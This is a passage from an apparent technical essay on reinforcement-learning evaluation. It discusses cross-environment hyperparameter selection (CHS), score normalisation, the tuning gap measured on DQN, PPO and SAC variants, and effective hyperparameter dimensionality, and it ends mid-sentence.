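P beats Q by 60 points in environment 1 and loses to it by 30 points in environment 2. On the percentile scale, the size of P's lead counts in its favor. On the CDF scale, the 60-point lead counts as only 0.2, because no other setting scores between P and Q, while the 30-point deficit counts as 0.6, because R and S lie in between. If the experimenters had left R and S out of the sweep, P and Q would have tied on CDF score. R and S can't win on either scale but still affect the choice, much as a candidate with no chance can affect an election in which voters rank the candidates and each rank earns points.

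Normalizing by human scores could favour either setting. If random play scores 0 in both environments and the human scores 10 in environment 1 and 100 in environment 2, P has the higher mean normalized score, 5.25 to 2.4. If we swap the two human scores, Q has the higher mean, 4.2 to 3.0.

None of these scales is correct in general. An engineer who knows what a point is worth in each environment should use that knowledge instead of the CDF. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson and colleagues suggest that experimenters could use the best and worst possible returns, if known, as the ends of the scale, but warn that the resulting ratios can be sensitive to the choice of range. A tuning gap of 0.2 on the CDF scale is a different quantity from a gap of 0.2 on the percentile scale, so readers shouldn't compare them directly.

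### The best average or the best worst case

Even with an agreed scale, the highest average is only one way to define the best setting. Patterson and colleagues also tried choosing the setting whose score in its worst environment is highest:

$$\max_{h} \; \min_{e} \; \mathbb{E}\left[N_e(G) \mid e, h\right]$$

One setting might score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 in three environments, while another scores 0.6 in all three. Ranking settings by their mean score favors the first, which averages 0.7, while ranking them by their worst score favors the second.

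The mean gives equal weight to equal gains on an almost solved task and a hard one, and a setting that fails in some environments can still be chosen if it does well enough in others. This happened to DeepQ, a variant of DQN that squares its errors instead of limiting the influence of large ones. Its champion setting did worse than random play in two of the six environments, although DeepQ could learn both tasks when tuned separately for each.

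Selecting by the worst case discourages such sacrifices, but it can let one environment dominate the choice. For many of DQN's settings the worst environment was Cartpole, and for DeepQ it was Mountain Car. Under this rule, improving DQN on Cartpole would produce a large gain, while a small improvement on Acrobot would change nothing. CDF scores are also relative to the pool, so a setting can have its lowest score on a task it solves if most other runs solve that task slightly better.

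Patterson and colleagues found that, on their six tasks, worst-case selection gave very similar results to selection by the mean. Its results also varied somewhat less between simulated experiments, which might seem surprising because the minimum depends on the few runs from a single environment. However, both neural-network algorithms remained erratic on Lunar Lander, a task in which the agent has to land a spacecraft.

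Experimenters must also choose how to summarise several runs of the same setting within a single environment. For DQN on Cartpole, a step size of 2⁻⁹ (about 0.002) had the best mean score, the smaller 2⁻¹⁰ had the best top runs, and the larger 2⁻⁷ was the safest against complete failure. CHS as published uses the mean over runs, so it can favour a setting that often fails if its good runs are good enough.

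Castro would rather avoid aggregate scores altogether. He argues that hyperparameter sensitivity and the resulting ranking of algorithms vary so widely between environments that an overall score hides important differences. CHS partly answers this objection, because its fourth step gives a reliable score for the champion setting in every environment as well as the average. Experimenters still need per-environment tuning to find out how well a different setting would have done in each environment.

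### Why pooling needs fewer runs

With three runs in one environment, it is hard to tell a good setting from a lucky one. CHS doesn't need to identify the best setting in any particular environment, only the one with the best average, and every run in every environment contributes to that average. If the normalised scores of single runs have a standard deviation of σ, and this is about the same in each environment, then the standard error of a setting's overall average is

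$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n \, |\mathcal{E}|}}$$

If a setting's score has a standard deviation of σ = 0.3 across runs, three runs per environment give its mean score a standard error of 0.17 in a single environment and 0.07 when averaged over six. Reaching 0.07 in each environment separately would take 18 runs per setting in each environment instead of three.

Patterson and colleagues write that the number of runs CHS needs is proportional only to the number of environments, while per-environment tuning needs runs proportional to the number of environments times the number of settings. This makes sense only as a statement about each setting, because the preliminary sweep still has to run every setting in every environment, so its number of runs grows with both. CHS reduces the number of repetitions.

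Pooling can also make settings harder to rank, because differences between them can cancel across environments. If setting P is much better than setting Q in environment 1 but worse in environment 2, their averages are closer together than their scores in environment 1, so it takes more runs to tell which average is higher. However, choosing the wrong setting when the averages are nearly equal lowers average performance only slightly.

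The benefit of CHS grows with the number of environments. Patterson and colleagues used it on 28 simulated control tasks to compare two versions of DDPG, which explores by adding random noise to its actions. Some researchers had used noise that drifts gradually from one step to the next, and others had used independent noise at each step. The sweep covered 36 settings with three runs per task, so each setting had 84 runs. CHS chose the same setting for both versions, and 840 fresh runs of each showed no meaningful difference in average performance. The drifting noise did better on only 10 of the 28 tasks.

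### What the procedure costs

Patterson and colleagues compared four algorithms on the six small tasks. DQN and DeepQ had 48 settings each, and a run took 20 minutes on an older processor. The other two algorithms, which use a simpler method in place of a neural network, had 72 settings each, and a run took two minutes. For all four algorithms, CHS with three tuning runs and 250 fresh runs took 1,762 hours of processor time, while per-environment tuning with ten runs took about 2,208 hours.

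These figures do not cover the same work. The 2,208 hours pay only for the sweep, with no fresh runs afterwards. Working from the run times and the numbers of settings, we can split the totals and add the missing cases:

| Procedure | Sweep (hours) | Fresh runs (hours) | Total (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHS, 3 tuning runs, 250 fresh runs | 662 | 1,100 | 1,762 |
| Per-environment, 10 tuning runs, no fresh runs | 2,208 | 0 | 2,208 |
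| Per-environment, 10 tuning runs, 250 fresh runs | 2,208 | 1,100 | 3,308 |
| Per-environment, 3 tuning runs, 250 fresh runs | 662 | 1,100 | 1,762 |

With equal numbers of runs, CHS and per-environment tuning take the same amount of compute. Re-evaluation also takes the same amount, because both procedures leave one setting to rerun in each environment. The whole saving depends on the claim that three tuning runs are enough for CHS but not for per-environment tuning.

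The evidence for that claim is fairly good. Patterson and colleagues simulated 10,000 experiments by drawing from a large set of stored runs, and CHS with three tuning runs put the four algorithms in the correct overall order every time. Per-environment tuning with ten runs got the order wrong in 31% of simulated experiments on Acrobot and 19% on Cliff World, but never on Cartpole. The comparison is slightly uneven because one overall ranking is easier to get right than a separate ranking for each environment, though experimenters who only want an overall ranking can take advantage of that.

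Patterson and colleagues estimate that a complete experiment of this kind costs about $40 in rented computing and takes two days. They want small university laboratories to be able to afford sound experiments, and most could at this price. The larger demonstration with DDPG took about 1.3 years of GPU time.

### Choosing settings at random instead

Jordan and colleagues proposed an evaluation in which nobody picks a best setting. They wanted to know which algorithms perform well in many environments "with little or no environment-specific tuning", so they required each algorithm to be "complete", meaning that it can run on a new environment given only basic facts such as the number of available actions. Designers may meet this requirement with any rule that sets the hyperparameters automatically. Existing algorithms have no such rule, so Jordan and colleagues specified a range for each hyperparameter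 and drew a new random setting for every run.

The resulting average includes bad settings as well as good ones, so it measures how well an algorithm is likely to do for someone who doesn't know how to set it, whereas CHS measures how well the algorithm can do with its best single setting. Suppose algorithm X has ten settings, of which one scores 1.0 in every environment and the other nine score 0, while all ten settings of algorithm Y score 0.5. X beats Y by 1.0 to 0.5 under CHS, but loses by 0.1 to 0.5 when settings are chosen at random. A user who can take X's good setting from a published paper should prefer X, provided the setting also works in the user's own environment, but a user without such guidance should prefer Y.

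Random sampling avoids selection optimism and selection regret because it doesn't select a best setting. It also uses every run in the final result, whereas the usual procedure of tuning and then re-evaluating discards the tuning runs. But the result depends on the ranges sampled. If the experimenters added ten more useless settings to X's range, its average would fall from 0.1 to 0.05, even though its best setting would be just as good. Patterson and colleagues make this objection, and argue that CHS is easier to use and takes less compute.

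CHS gives every environment the same weight, so a suite with many near-copies of one task favours algorithms that suit that task. Jordan and colleagues instead set the weights by solving a two-player game. One player picks an algorithm and tries to maximise its score, while the other picks an environment and a reference algorithm for the normalisation and tries to minimise that score. The resulting weights are hard for any algorithm to exploit.

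One study tested 11 algorithms in 15 small environments, running each algorithm 10,000 times per environment with random hyperparameter settings. Two algorithms that adapt their own step size scored 0.46 and 0.44, and no other algorithm scored above 0.16. PPO scored lowest, at 0.05, but its confidence interval was wide enough that it could have ranked anywhere from third to last. Every algorithm performed almost optimally when its random settings happened to be good. The algorithms differed mainly in how often this happened and how often learning broke down completely, which a comparison of tuned scores would not have shown.

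For this method, Jordan and colleagues recommend 1,000 to 10,000 runs per algorithm and environment to detect differences reliably. That many runs is feasible for tasks that take seconds but not for Atari games.

### How a laboratory can still game CHS

Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that CHS does not fully prevent gaming. A laboratory can favor its own algorithm by giving it a very large sweep, or by repeating the whole procedure several times and adjusting the candidate settings after each round, while giving competitors one modest sweep. Laboratories with more computing power can do more of this. The fresh runs in the fourth step do not prevent it, because they remove only the effect of lucky seeds, not the selected setting's fit to the chosen environments.

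Patterson and colleagues recommend giving every algorithm the same number of settings as a minimum for fair comparisons. This limits the first tactic, but it limits the second only if the laboratory also reports its earlier rounds.

Experimenters can also influence the result through their choice of environments. Patterson and colleagues use the example of layer normalisation, which rescales signals inside a neural network and which they say strongly favours tasks with images as input. If all the environments in a benchmark used images, layer normalisation would score well under CHS and look like a general improvement. Adding even one environment without images would lower its score.

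## How far scores fall on six small control tasks

Patterson and colleagues ran four algorithms on six small tasks, 250 times for every hyperparameter setting, to measure how much an algorithm's score falls when it must use the same setting on every task. The drop was substantial and varied widely, reaching almost 0.4 in some cases on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Four algorithms and six tasks

Two of the algorithms, DQN and DeepQ, use neural networks and differ only in that DeepQ squares every error while DQN limits the influence of large ones.

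The other two, QLearning and ESARSA, use tile coding, an older and simpler method. A tile coder lays several offset grids, called tilings, over the possible observations. Each observation falls into one tile of every grid, and the agent estimates the value of an action by adding the weights it has learned for those tiles. This works best when the agent observes only a few numbers. A grid with eight tiles along each dimension has 64 tiles for two observed numbers, but 262,144 for the six in Acrobot.

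QLearning and ESARSA differ in how they value the next state. QLearning uses the value of the best next action, as DQN does. ESARSA, short for expected SARSA, averages over the actions the agent might really take. All the agents explore by choosing a random action 10% of the time, so ESARSA's fresh estimate of the return is

$$R + \gamma \left[ 0.9 \max_a q(S', a) + 0.1 \, \overline{q}(S') \right]$$

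where the last term is the average value of all actions in the next state. The difference matters next to a cliff, where one random step in the wrong direction is expensive.

Patterson and colleagues picked tasks that would bring out differences between these algorithms:

| Environment | Task | Why they included it |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | Swing up a two-link arm | Six observed values make tile coding difficult |
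| Cartpole | Balance a pole on a cart | Earlier work suggested a stark difference between DQN and DeepQ |
| Cliff World | Cross a grid without falling off a cliff | Separates QLearning from ESARSA, and the sudden penalty may upset DeepQ |
| Lunar Lander | Land a spacecraft | Too many observed values for tile coding, and a reward that guides the agent in detail |
| Mountain Car | Rock a weak car up a hill | Same reason as Cartpole |
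| Puddle World | Reach a goal while avoiding puddles | Suits tile coding and challenges neural networks |

The six tasks don't include any where exploration is especially hard, because all four algorithms explore in the same simple way and would not have differed much on them. No algorithm came close to the best possible performance on all six tasks.

The sweep covered 48 settings each for DQN and DeepQ, with step sizes from 2⁻¹² to 2⁻⁵ (about 0.0002 to 0.03). QLearning and ESARSA had 72 settings each, covering every combination of eight step sizes from 2⁻⁹ to 2⁻², three numbers of tilings (8, 16 or 32) and three grid resolutions (2, 4 or 8 tiles). Each run lasted 200,000 learning steps, or 250,000 in Lunar Lander. The data set holds 360,000 runs, 250 for each of the 240 settings in each of six environments.

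### Ten thousand simulated papers

Patterson and colleagues treated this data set as the truth and used it to simulate much smaller experiments. To simulate one paper, they drew three of the 250 stored runs, with replacement, for each setting in each environment. They used the CHS procedure to choose a shared setting from these runs, then evaluated that setting on many more. Because the runs already existed, they could repeat this 10,000 times without training anything new.

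To measure the drop, they also used all 250 runs to find a near-optimal setting for each algorithm in each environment. They then subtracted the score of the simulated paper's shared setting in that environment:

$$\text{drop}_e = \mathbb{E}\left[N_e(G) \mid e, h_e^*\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[N_e(G) \mid e, h_{\text{CHS}}\right]$$

Here h* is the near-optimal setting for environment e, and N is the CDF normalisation, which scores a run by the fraction of pooled runs it beats.

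The best setting is chosen and scored on the same 250 runs, so its score is still biased slightly upward, but the bias can't be large. If normalised scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs, the average of 250 runs has a standard error of 0.019. Even if all 72 settings of a tile-coded algorithm were equally good, the highest average would overstate that setting's true score by only about 0.045.

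### The size of the drop

Patterson and colleagues call the drop substantial and its variance high. The only number they give in the text is "almost 0.4" "for some runs", which probably means some of the simulated papers. They plot the drop separately for each algorithm and environment, so this number most likely comes from one algorithm in one environment and is not the average drop across the six tasks.

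A loss of 0.4 is large on this scale. An algorithm that falls from 0.9 to 0.5 goes from beating 90% of the runs in the pool to beating half of them. We would expect a score of about 0.5 from an algorithm and setting picked at random from the sweep, so the algorithm would have lost nearly everything it gained from tuning.

However, the CDF score doesn't measure how much return the agent lost. If many other runs in the pool also fail, an agent can go from solving a task to failing completely while its CDF score drops only moderately. Learning curves in the original units are a better guide to whether the agent still works.

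Scores dropped far more for the tile-coded algorithms than for the neural-network ones, which Patterson and colleagues attribute to the larger number of settings. Yet the tile-coded algorithms were also the two best overall under the shared setting. An algorithm with a high tuned score can lose much of it and still perform well at one setting.

### How much comes from choosing with three runs

Because the experimenters chose the shared setting from only three runs per environment, the average drop contains some selection regret as well as the tuning gap. For a single environment, the split is

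$$\mu_e(h_e^*) - \mu_e(\hat{h}) = \left[\mu_e(h_e^*) - \mu_e(h^*)\right] + \left[\mu_e(h^*) - \mu_e(\hat{h})\right]$$

where μ is a true mean, h* without a subscript is the shared setting with the highest true average, and ĥ is the one that three runs select. The left-hand bracket is the cost of sharing a setting, and the right-hand bracket is the effect of choosing it from so few runs. In a single environment, the right-hand bracket can be negative, because a wrongly chosen setting may happen to suit that environment better than the true champion does.

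There is some evidence that the average regret was small. Across the simulated papers, the step sizes chosen with CHS stayed in a narrow range, while those chosen by tuning each environment separately varied widely. A choice that hardly changes when the experimenters draw new runs is probably close to the one they would make with 250 runs.

The drop still varied a great deal between simulated papers. Noise in the final evaluation can't explain this, because the average of 250 scores between 0 and 1 has a standard error of at most 0.03. Different simulated papers must have chosen settings that performed quite differently in the same environment. Overall regret could still be small if a setting that loses on one task makes up for it on another. But the largest drops probably include some bad luck in the choice, and a laboratory that tuned its shared setting more carefully might not see losses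 of 0.4. I would treat 0.4 as an extreme case, not as an estimate of the tuning gap.

### DeepQ in Cliff World and Lunar Lander

In the worst failure, DeepQ with one shared setting did worse in Cliff World and Lunar Lander than an agent that picks actions uniformly at random, even though it looked reliable when tuned separately for each environment. Patterson and colleagues showed this in an example that plotted each algorithm's learning curves under both kinds of tuning. They chose the settings from three runs and drew each curve from 250.

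The shared setting fails there because CHS maximises an average. Losing 0.6 in each of two environments lowers the six-task average by 0.2, and a gain of slightly more than 0.3 in each of the other four outweighs that loss. Patterson and colleagues explain that DeepQ's best available outcome came from sacrificing these two tasks.

The squared error may have made this conflict worse. Suppose an ordinary step in Cliff World produces an error of 1 and a fall produces an error of 100. With a squared loss, the fall's error contributes 100 times as much to the gradient as the ordinary step's, while with a loss clipped at 1 the two contribute equally. A step size that works on a task with small errors could then be far too large near the cliff. Patterson and colleagues chose Cliff World partly because they expected such penalties to give DQN a slight advantage. But they did not test whether the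 penalties caused the failure, and common optimisers rescale updates in ways that reduce the difference.

DeepQ's best single setting fails completely on a third of the tasks, and the separately tuned curves don't show this.

### Why no single step size suits DQN

DQN's results in Cartpole and Puddle World make the conflict between environments easier to see. In Puddle World, its runs end in one of two ways, with a return near −200 or near −600. Smaller step sizes don't improve the good runs, but they make good runs more common. If a fraction p of the runs are good, the mean return is roughly

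$$-600 + 400p$$

so increasing p from 0.25 to 0.75 would raise the mean from −500 to −300, even though the best runs were no better than before.

In Cartpole, by contrast, the mean score is highest at a step size of 2⁻⁹. Smaller step sizes lower the mean in Cartpole but still help in Puddle World, which is why few step sizes suit both tasks.

Looking at one environment at a time would not reveal this problem. Suppose the five largest of the eight step sizes worked in one task and the four smallest worked in another. Each task would seem easy to tune, since about half of the values work, but only one value would work in both. If a third task needed a different value, no step size would work in all three. In the real experiment, no step size let DQN solve more than half of the six environments.

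Lunar Lander is difficult for another reason, because DQN is sensitive to its step size there even when tuned for that task alone. Some settings are also unstable. At a step size of 2⁻⁹, there is a cluster of good runs and a long tail of worse ones, which an experiment with three runs will probably miss. If one run in ten failed, for example, all three runs would succeed 73% of the time, and the setting would look reliable.

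### The ranking of the algorithms

Despite these losses, the four algorithms in the learning-curve example ranked in the same order under both tuning methods. ESARSA came first, followed by QLearning, DeepQ and DQN. The choice of tuning method did, however, change how reliable the algorithms looked.

The overall ranking can hide failure on individual tasks. Under the shared setting, DeepQ ranks above DQN because its average over all six tasks is higher, even though it does worse than random play on two of them. Patterson and colleagues concluded that none of the algorithms they tested with CHS, including DDPG on the larger suite, performed well.

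### How far the result extends

Patterson and colleagues tested algorithms that were already old, and they used six small tasks because 250 runs per setting would have been impractical on large ones. They chose the tasks to expose differences between algorithms, which may have produced stronger conflicts than a random sample of tasks would.

On the other hand, the sweep varied only three hyperparameters per algorithm, and a wider sweep might have shown a larger benefit from separate tuning. In the continuous-control experiments of *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, the three most influential hyperparameters accounted for 54% to 78% of the total association between hyperparameter values and performance, depending on the algorithm. But the most influential hyperparameters often differed between environments, so a sweep of the same three everywhere could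 miss some of the conflict between environments.

The 28-task experiment with DDPG doesn't fill this gap, because Patterson and colleagues did not tune DDPG separately for each task. On WalkerRun, for instance, one version of DDPG did much better than the other, but they could not tell whether this was a real advantage or a result of the compromise involved in CHS.

No exact repeat of the six-task measurement appears to have been published as of late 2026. Three members of the original team came close in *Investigating the Utility of Mirror Descent in Off-policy Actor-Critic* (Neumann, He and colleagues, 2025). They tuned newer algorithms on small tasks that included Acrobot and Mountain Car, and on three simulated robots, choosing one setting for each group of tasks. They compared the algorithms only at these shared settings, so they didn't measure how far scores fall when a shared setting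 replaces per-task tuning. Adkins and colleagues did measure this gap, but for variants of PPO on simulated robots.

Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) made the closest later measurement in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*. They tested SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that rewards its policy for keeping its actions varied, along with six variants of SAC and two other algorithms. Their 14 tasks included Acrobot, Cartpole and Mountain Car. For each algorithm and task, they tried about 64 random hyperparameter settings, with three to five runs per setting, and computed the tuning gap with Adkins and colleagues' formula. They then divided the gap by the per-environment tuned score, because an algorithm that performs poorly everywhere has a small gap and would otherwise look robust.

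On the seven tasks with discrete actions, SAC and its strongest variants scored roughly 20% to 30% lower with one shared setting than with per-task tuning. On the seven with continuous actions, the drop was 17.5% for SAC, 13.8% for its best variant and 37.9% for PPO. PPO's drop may be larger partly because Kleuker and colleagues centred the search on a configuration tuned for SAC.

These gaps also contain more selection optimism than the drop in the six-task experiment, because Kleuker and colleagues computed them from the same few runs they used to pick the best settings. Suppose all 64 settings were equally good in all seven tasks, with three runs each and a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs. The best setting in each task would score about 0.14 too high and the best shared setting about 0.05 too high, so luck alone would create a gap of around 0.08. Real settings differ in quality,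 so luck probably accounts for less than this. Even so, the results suggest that the drop is not limited to DQN and tile coding.

A smaller experiment shows how using only three runs can make such comparisons unreliable. *The Cell Must Go On* (2025), which introduces a test environment based on the online game Agar.io, tried settings tuned for one mini-game in others. DQN's peak performance barely changed, perhaps because the mini-games were variations on collecting pellets. SAC sometimes did better with settings tuned for another mini-game than with its own. This could not happen if the searches covered the same candidates and measured them accurately. The paper notes that three seeds per setting were too few for an accurate estimate.

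## Whether a better score means a better algorithm or more dependence on tuning

Researchers often modify an existing algorithm and report that the new version scores higher. If they tuned both versions separately for each environment, the change may help with any reasonable hyperparameter setting, or only when the hyperparameters are tuned for each environment. To tell these cases apart, Adkins and colleagues proposed reporting the tuning gap next to the tuned score, and tested this on PPO and six modified versions of it.

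### Six changes meant to make tuning easier

All six versions normalise some quantity inside PPO, which should reduce the differences in scale between environments and let one setting work in more of them.

Three of the versions rescale the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. PPO makes actions with high advantages more likely.

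| Version | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Per-minibatch advantage normalisation | Subtracts the mean of the advantages in each training batch and divides by their standard deviation |
| Advantage percentile scaling | Divides advantages by the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns |
| Lower-bounded percentile scaling | Does the same, but never divides by less than a fixed threshold |
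| Symlog value targets | Compresses the returns that the critic learns to predict |
| Zero-mean observation normalisation | Subtracts the running mean of the observations and divides by their standard deviation |
| Symlog observations | Compresses the observations |

The symlog function shrinks large numbers much more than small ones:

$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x| + 1)$$

Symlog turns 10 into 2.4 and 1,000 into 6.9. Both kinds of percentile scaling and both uses of symlog come from DreamerV3, which was designed to work across many domains with one setting.

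Rescaling advantages to the same scale in every environment might also allow one entropy coefficient to suit all of them. PPO's policy update adds the entropy bonus to a term that depends on the advantages, so the right coefficient depends on how large the advantages are.

Adkins and colleagues ran all seven versions in Ant, Halfcheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d, using the same grid of 625 settings. The grid spaced the entropy coefficient and both step sizes by factors of ten, with step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.1. They did 200 runs for each combination of version, setting and environment, which came to 4,375,000 runs of three million steps each and took about 4.5 years of GPU time. A run's score was its average return during learning, so it depended on how fast the agent learned as well as on the final result.

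Some settings near the edges of the grid diverged. The experimenters dropped any setting that diverged in more than 10% of a version's runs, and averaged the others over the runs that did not diverge. A setting that scores 1.0 in 92% of its runs and diverges in the other 8% therefore counts as 1.0, even though its average would be 0.92 if diverged runs were scored as 0. The reported scores may somewhat overstate the performance of settings on the edge of stability.

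### The performance-sensitivity plane

Adkins and colleagues plot each algorithm on what they call the performance-sensitivity plane, with its tuning gap on the horizontal axis and its per-environment tuned score on the vertical axis. They put plain PPO at the centre as the reference algorithm and draw a diagonal through it along which score and gap rise by equal amounts.

Since the tuned score minus the gap is the shared setting's score, every point on the diagonal has the same shared score as the reference. Points above it have a higher shared score, and points below it have a lower one. The plane has five regions, shown here with invented numbers:

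| Region | Change from the reference | Tuned score | Tuning gap | Shared score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | None | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 1 | Higher score, smaller gap | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Score rises more than the gap | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Gap falls more than the score | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 4 | Gap rises more than the score | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 5 | Lower score, larger gap | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

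An algorithm in region 4 beats the reference when researchers tune for each environment and loses to it when they use one setting for all of them. In region 3 the reverse is true. Adkins and colleagues say an algorithm in region 4 may be adequate for someone who wants the highest score on a particular benchmark and doesn't mind the tuning.

The plane also distinguishes a robust algorithm from one that fails everywhere. Both have a small gap, but the failing algorithm lies far below the diagonal.

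### Where the PPO versions landed

None of the six changes both raised PPO's tuned score and reduced its gap:

| Version | Tuned score | Tuning gap | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-minibatch advantage normalisation | Higher | Larger, but by less than the score | 2 |
| Advantage percentile scaling | Higher | Larger, and by more than the score | 4 |
| Lower-bounded percentile scaling | Higher | Larger, and by more than the score | 4 |
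| Symlog value targets | Lower | Perhaps slightly larger | 5 |
| Zero-mean observation normalisation | About the same | Perhaps slightly smaller | Unclear |
| Symlog observations | About the same | Perhaps slightly smaller | Unclear |

All three kinds of advantage normalisation improved the tuned score, so all three would have looked like improvements to PPO in a paper that tuned for each environment. Only per-minibatch normalisation also improved the shared score. With either kind of percentile scaling, the best shared setting did worse than plain PPO's best shared setting in the same five environments. The confidence intervals for the two observation changes are too wide to tell whether the gap changed.

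At the best hyperparameter setting for each environment, percentile scaling raised PPO's return by 11% in Walker2d and 6% in Swimmer, but lowered it by 4% in Halfcheetah and 11% in Ant. The lower-bounded version raised it by 9% in Walker2d and 23% in Swimmer, with similar losses in Halfcheetah and Ant. The return in Hopper hardly changed with either version.

With 200 runs per setting, luck had little influence on most of these numbers. For instance, plain PPO's best return in Halfcheetah is 2,312, with a standard error of about 12. The result in Swimmer is less certain. The lower-bounded version averaged 41 and plain PPO averaged 33, but the lower-bounded version's runs varied so much that its standard error is about 1.7. Choosing the best of several hundred settings has probably exaggerated its lead.

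The gap may have grown because the need for tuning moved from the entropy coefficient to the step size. Plain PPO's best entropy coefficient ranged from 0.001 to 0.1 across the five environments. With any of the three advantage normalisations, it stayed between 0.001 and 0.01, so normalisation seems to have reduced the need to tune it for each environment, as its supporters hoped. But with either kind of percentile scaling, the best actor step size ranged from 0.00001 in Hopper to 0.01 in Swimmer, a factor of 1,000, while for plain PPO it varied only by a factor of 10.

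This explanation is tentative because PPO with zero-mean observations had the same wide range of best actor step sizes, yet its gap was no larger than plain PPO's. Even when the best settings are far apart, a compromise can score almost as well.

Symlog value targets hurt performance most in Ant, where the best return fell from 39 to 9. An earlier study found them to be among the most helpful changes to PPO on Atari without reward clipping, but it did not tune the hyperparameters of the versions it compared. Adkins and colleagues suggest that reward sizes in their five environments may vary too little for symlog targets to help.

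An algorithm can have a higher tuned score without a larger gap. In the experiments of Kleuker and colleagues, the best variant of SAC trained its critic on returns computed over stored sequences of steps, while standard SAC uses single steps. On the seven continuous-action tasks, this variant had a clearly higher tuned score than SAC and roughly the same gap, so it also scored higher with the shared setting. It also used larger batches and a different update schedule, so the longer sequences may not account for all of the improvement. On the seven discrete-action tasks, no variant improved on SAC.

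### How the environments and the grid affect the result

A single unusual environment could produce the pattern seen for PPO. To check for this, Adkins and colleagues repeated the analysis five times, leaving out a different environment each time. The points moved, but most versions of PPO stayed in the same region relative to plain PPO.

This check shows that no single environment produced the overall pattern, but it is a mild test because the four remaining environments all involve simulated bodies learning to move. Adkins and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find substantial gaps among such similar tasks. They limit their claims to the environments they tested.

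They expect normalisation to make it somewhat harder to shrink the gap by adding easy environments. If nearly every setting scores between 990 and 1,000 in an easy environment, the percentile scale stretches those ten points to run from about 0 to 1, so differences that no user would care about can still add to the gap. Adding many near-copies of one environment would shrink the gap more reliably, since the same setting would score best in all of them.

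The coarse grid also affects the gap between per-environment and shared scores. If the best step size is 0.0001 in one environment and 0.001 in another, the best compromise may be about 0.0003, which was not on the grid. A finer grid could reduce the gap by including that value, or increase it by revealing a narrow peak in one environment that the coarse grid had missed.

Adkins and colleagues' results are also limited to performance during learning, and might differ for a user who cares only about the final policy. They plotted the plane again using only the rewards from the last 1,000 steps of each run, but found it difficult to draw conclusions because learning sometimes collapses in the middle or at the end of a run, which makes this measure noisy.

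### How many hyperparameters need tuning

Two algorithms can have the same tuned score and the same gap even though one needs a single hyperparameter tuned for each environment and the other needs dozens. Adkins and colleagues therefore added another measure, effective hyperparameter dimensionality. It is the smallest number of hyperparameters that a user must tune for each environment to keep 95% of the per-environment tuned score, while all the others stay at their values in the shared setting:

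$$d(\omega) = n(\omega) - \max_{\{h^e\}} \sum_{i=1}^{n(\omega)} \mathbb{1}\left[h_i^e = h_i^* \;\; \forall e \in \mathcal{E}\right]$$

subject to

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \Gamma(\omega, e, h^e) \;\geq\; 0.95 \, \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \max_h \Gamma(\omega, e, h)$$

Here n(ω) is the number of hyperparameters in the sweep, h* is the shared setting, and hᵉ is the setting used in environment e. The sum is the number of hyperparameters that keep their shared value in every environment. The maximum is the largest such number for which the average score can stay at or above the 95% threshold.

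Suppose an algorithm has two hyperparameters, a step size and an entropy coefficient, with two possible values each:

| Step size | Entropy coefficient | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Low | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Small | High | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.725 |
| Large | Low | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Large | High | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The shared setting, a small step size and a low entropy coefficient, has an average score of 0.80. Tuning both hyperparameters per environment raises the average by 0.125, to 0.925. Tuning only the step size and leaving the entropy coefficient low gives scores of 0.98 and 0.80 in the two environments, an average of 0.89. This exceeds 95% of the fully tuned score (about 0.88), so the effective dimensionality is 1.

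If the large step size with the low entropy coefficient scored 0.70 in environment 1 instead of 0.98, the tuned score, the shared score and the gap would all stay the same. But tuning only the step size would now give 0.80, and tuning only the entropy coefficient would give 0.825. The user would have to tune both, so the dimensionality would be 2.

The dimensionality is zero whenever the gap is at most 5% of the tuned score, because the shared setting then reaches the threshold without any per-environment tuning. Experimenters who have run a full grid can calculate the dimensionality from the stored results, and with four hyperparameters they have only 16 subsets to check.

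For PPO, Adkins and colleagues list the hyperparameters that raised the score most when tuned for each environment:

| Version | Best one to tune | Best two | Best three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | λ | λ, entropy coefficient | λ, entropy coefficient, critic step size |
| Per-minibatch advantage normalisation | λ | λ, critic step size | λ, entropy coefficient, critic step size |
| Both kinds of percentile scaling | Critic step size | λ, critic step size | λ, actor step size, critic step size |

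The best two hyperparameters to tune for plain PPO include the entropy coefficient, but the best three for either kind of percentile scaling do not. This fits the idea that the need for tuning moved to the step sizes.

The score levelled off after experimenters tuned three hyperparameters for some versions of PPO, but rose almost linearly up to all four for others. Percentile scaling needed more hyperparameters tuned than plain PPO did to reach 95% of its tuned score. It ranked below plain PPO without per-environment tuning, but above it when experimenters tuned all four hyperparameters.

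Both kinds of percentile scaling lie in the same region of the plane, but they differ in dimensionality. The lower-bounded version scored higher when only a few hyperparameters were tuned, so it is the better choice for a small search, which the gap alone would not have shown.

Knowing which hyperparameters matter can save a lot of computing. With five values each, tuning three hyperparameters takes 125 settings per environment, while tuning four takes 625. But the experimenters needed the full sweep to find out which three to tune, and the answer may not hold elsewhere. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* reports that the learning rate was the most influential hyperparameter for every algorithm on 54 Atari games, but that on 57 continuous-control environments it varied by algorithm which hyperparameter mattered most. The PPO sweep also covered only four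 of PPO's 24 hyperparameters, so the algorithm's real dimensionality could be higher.

### How many settings come close to the best

The gap and the dimensionality both assume that someone has found the best setting in each environment. They don't tell a user how hard it is to find. Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rates*, measured this by counting the settings that come close to the best one in a single environment:

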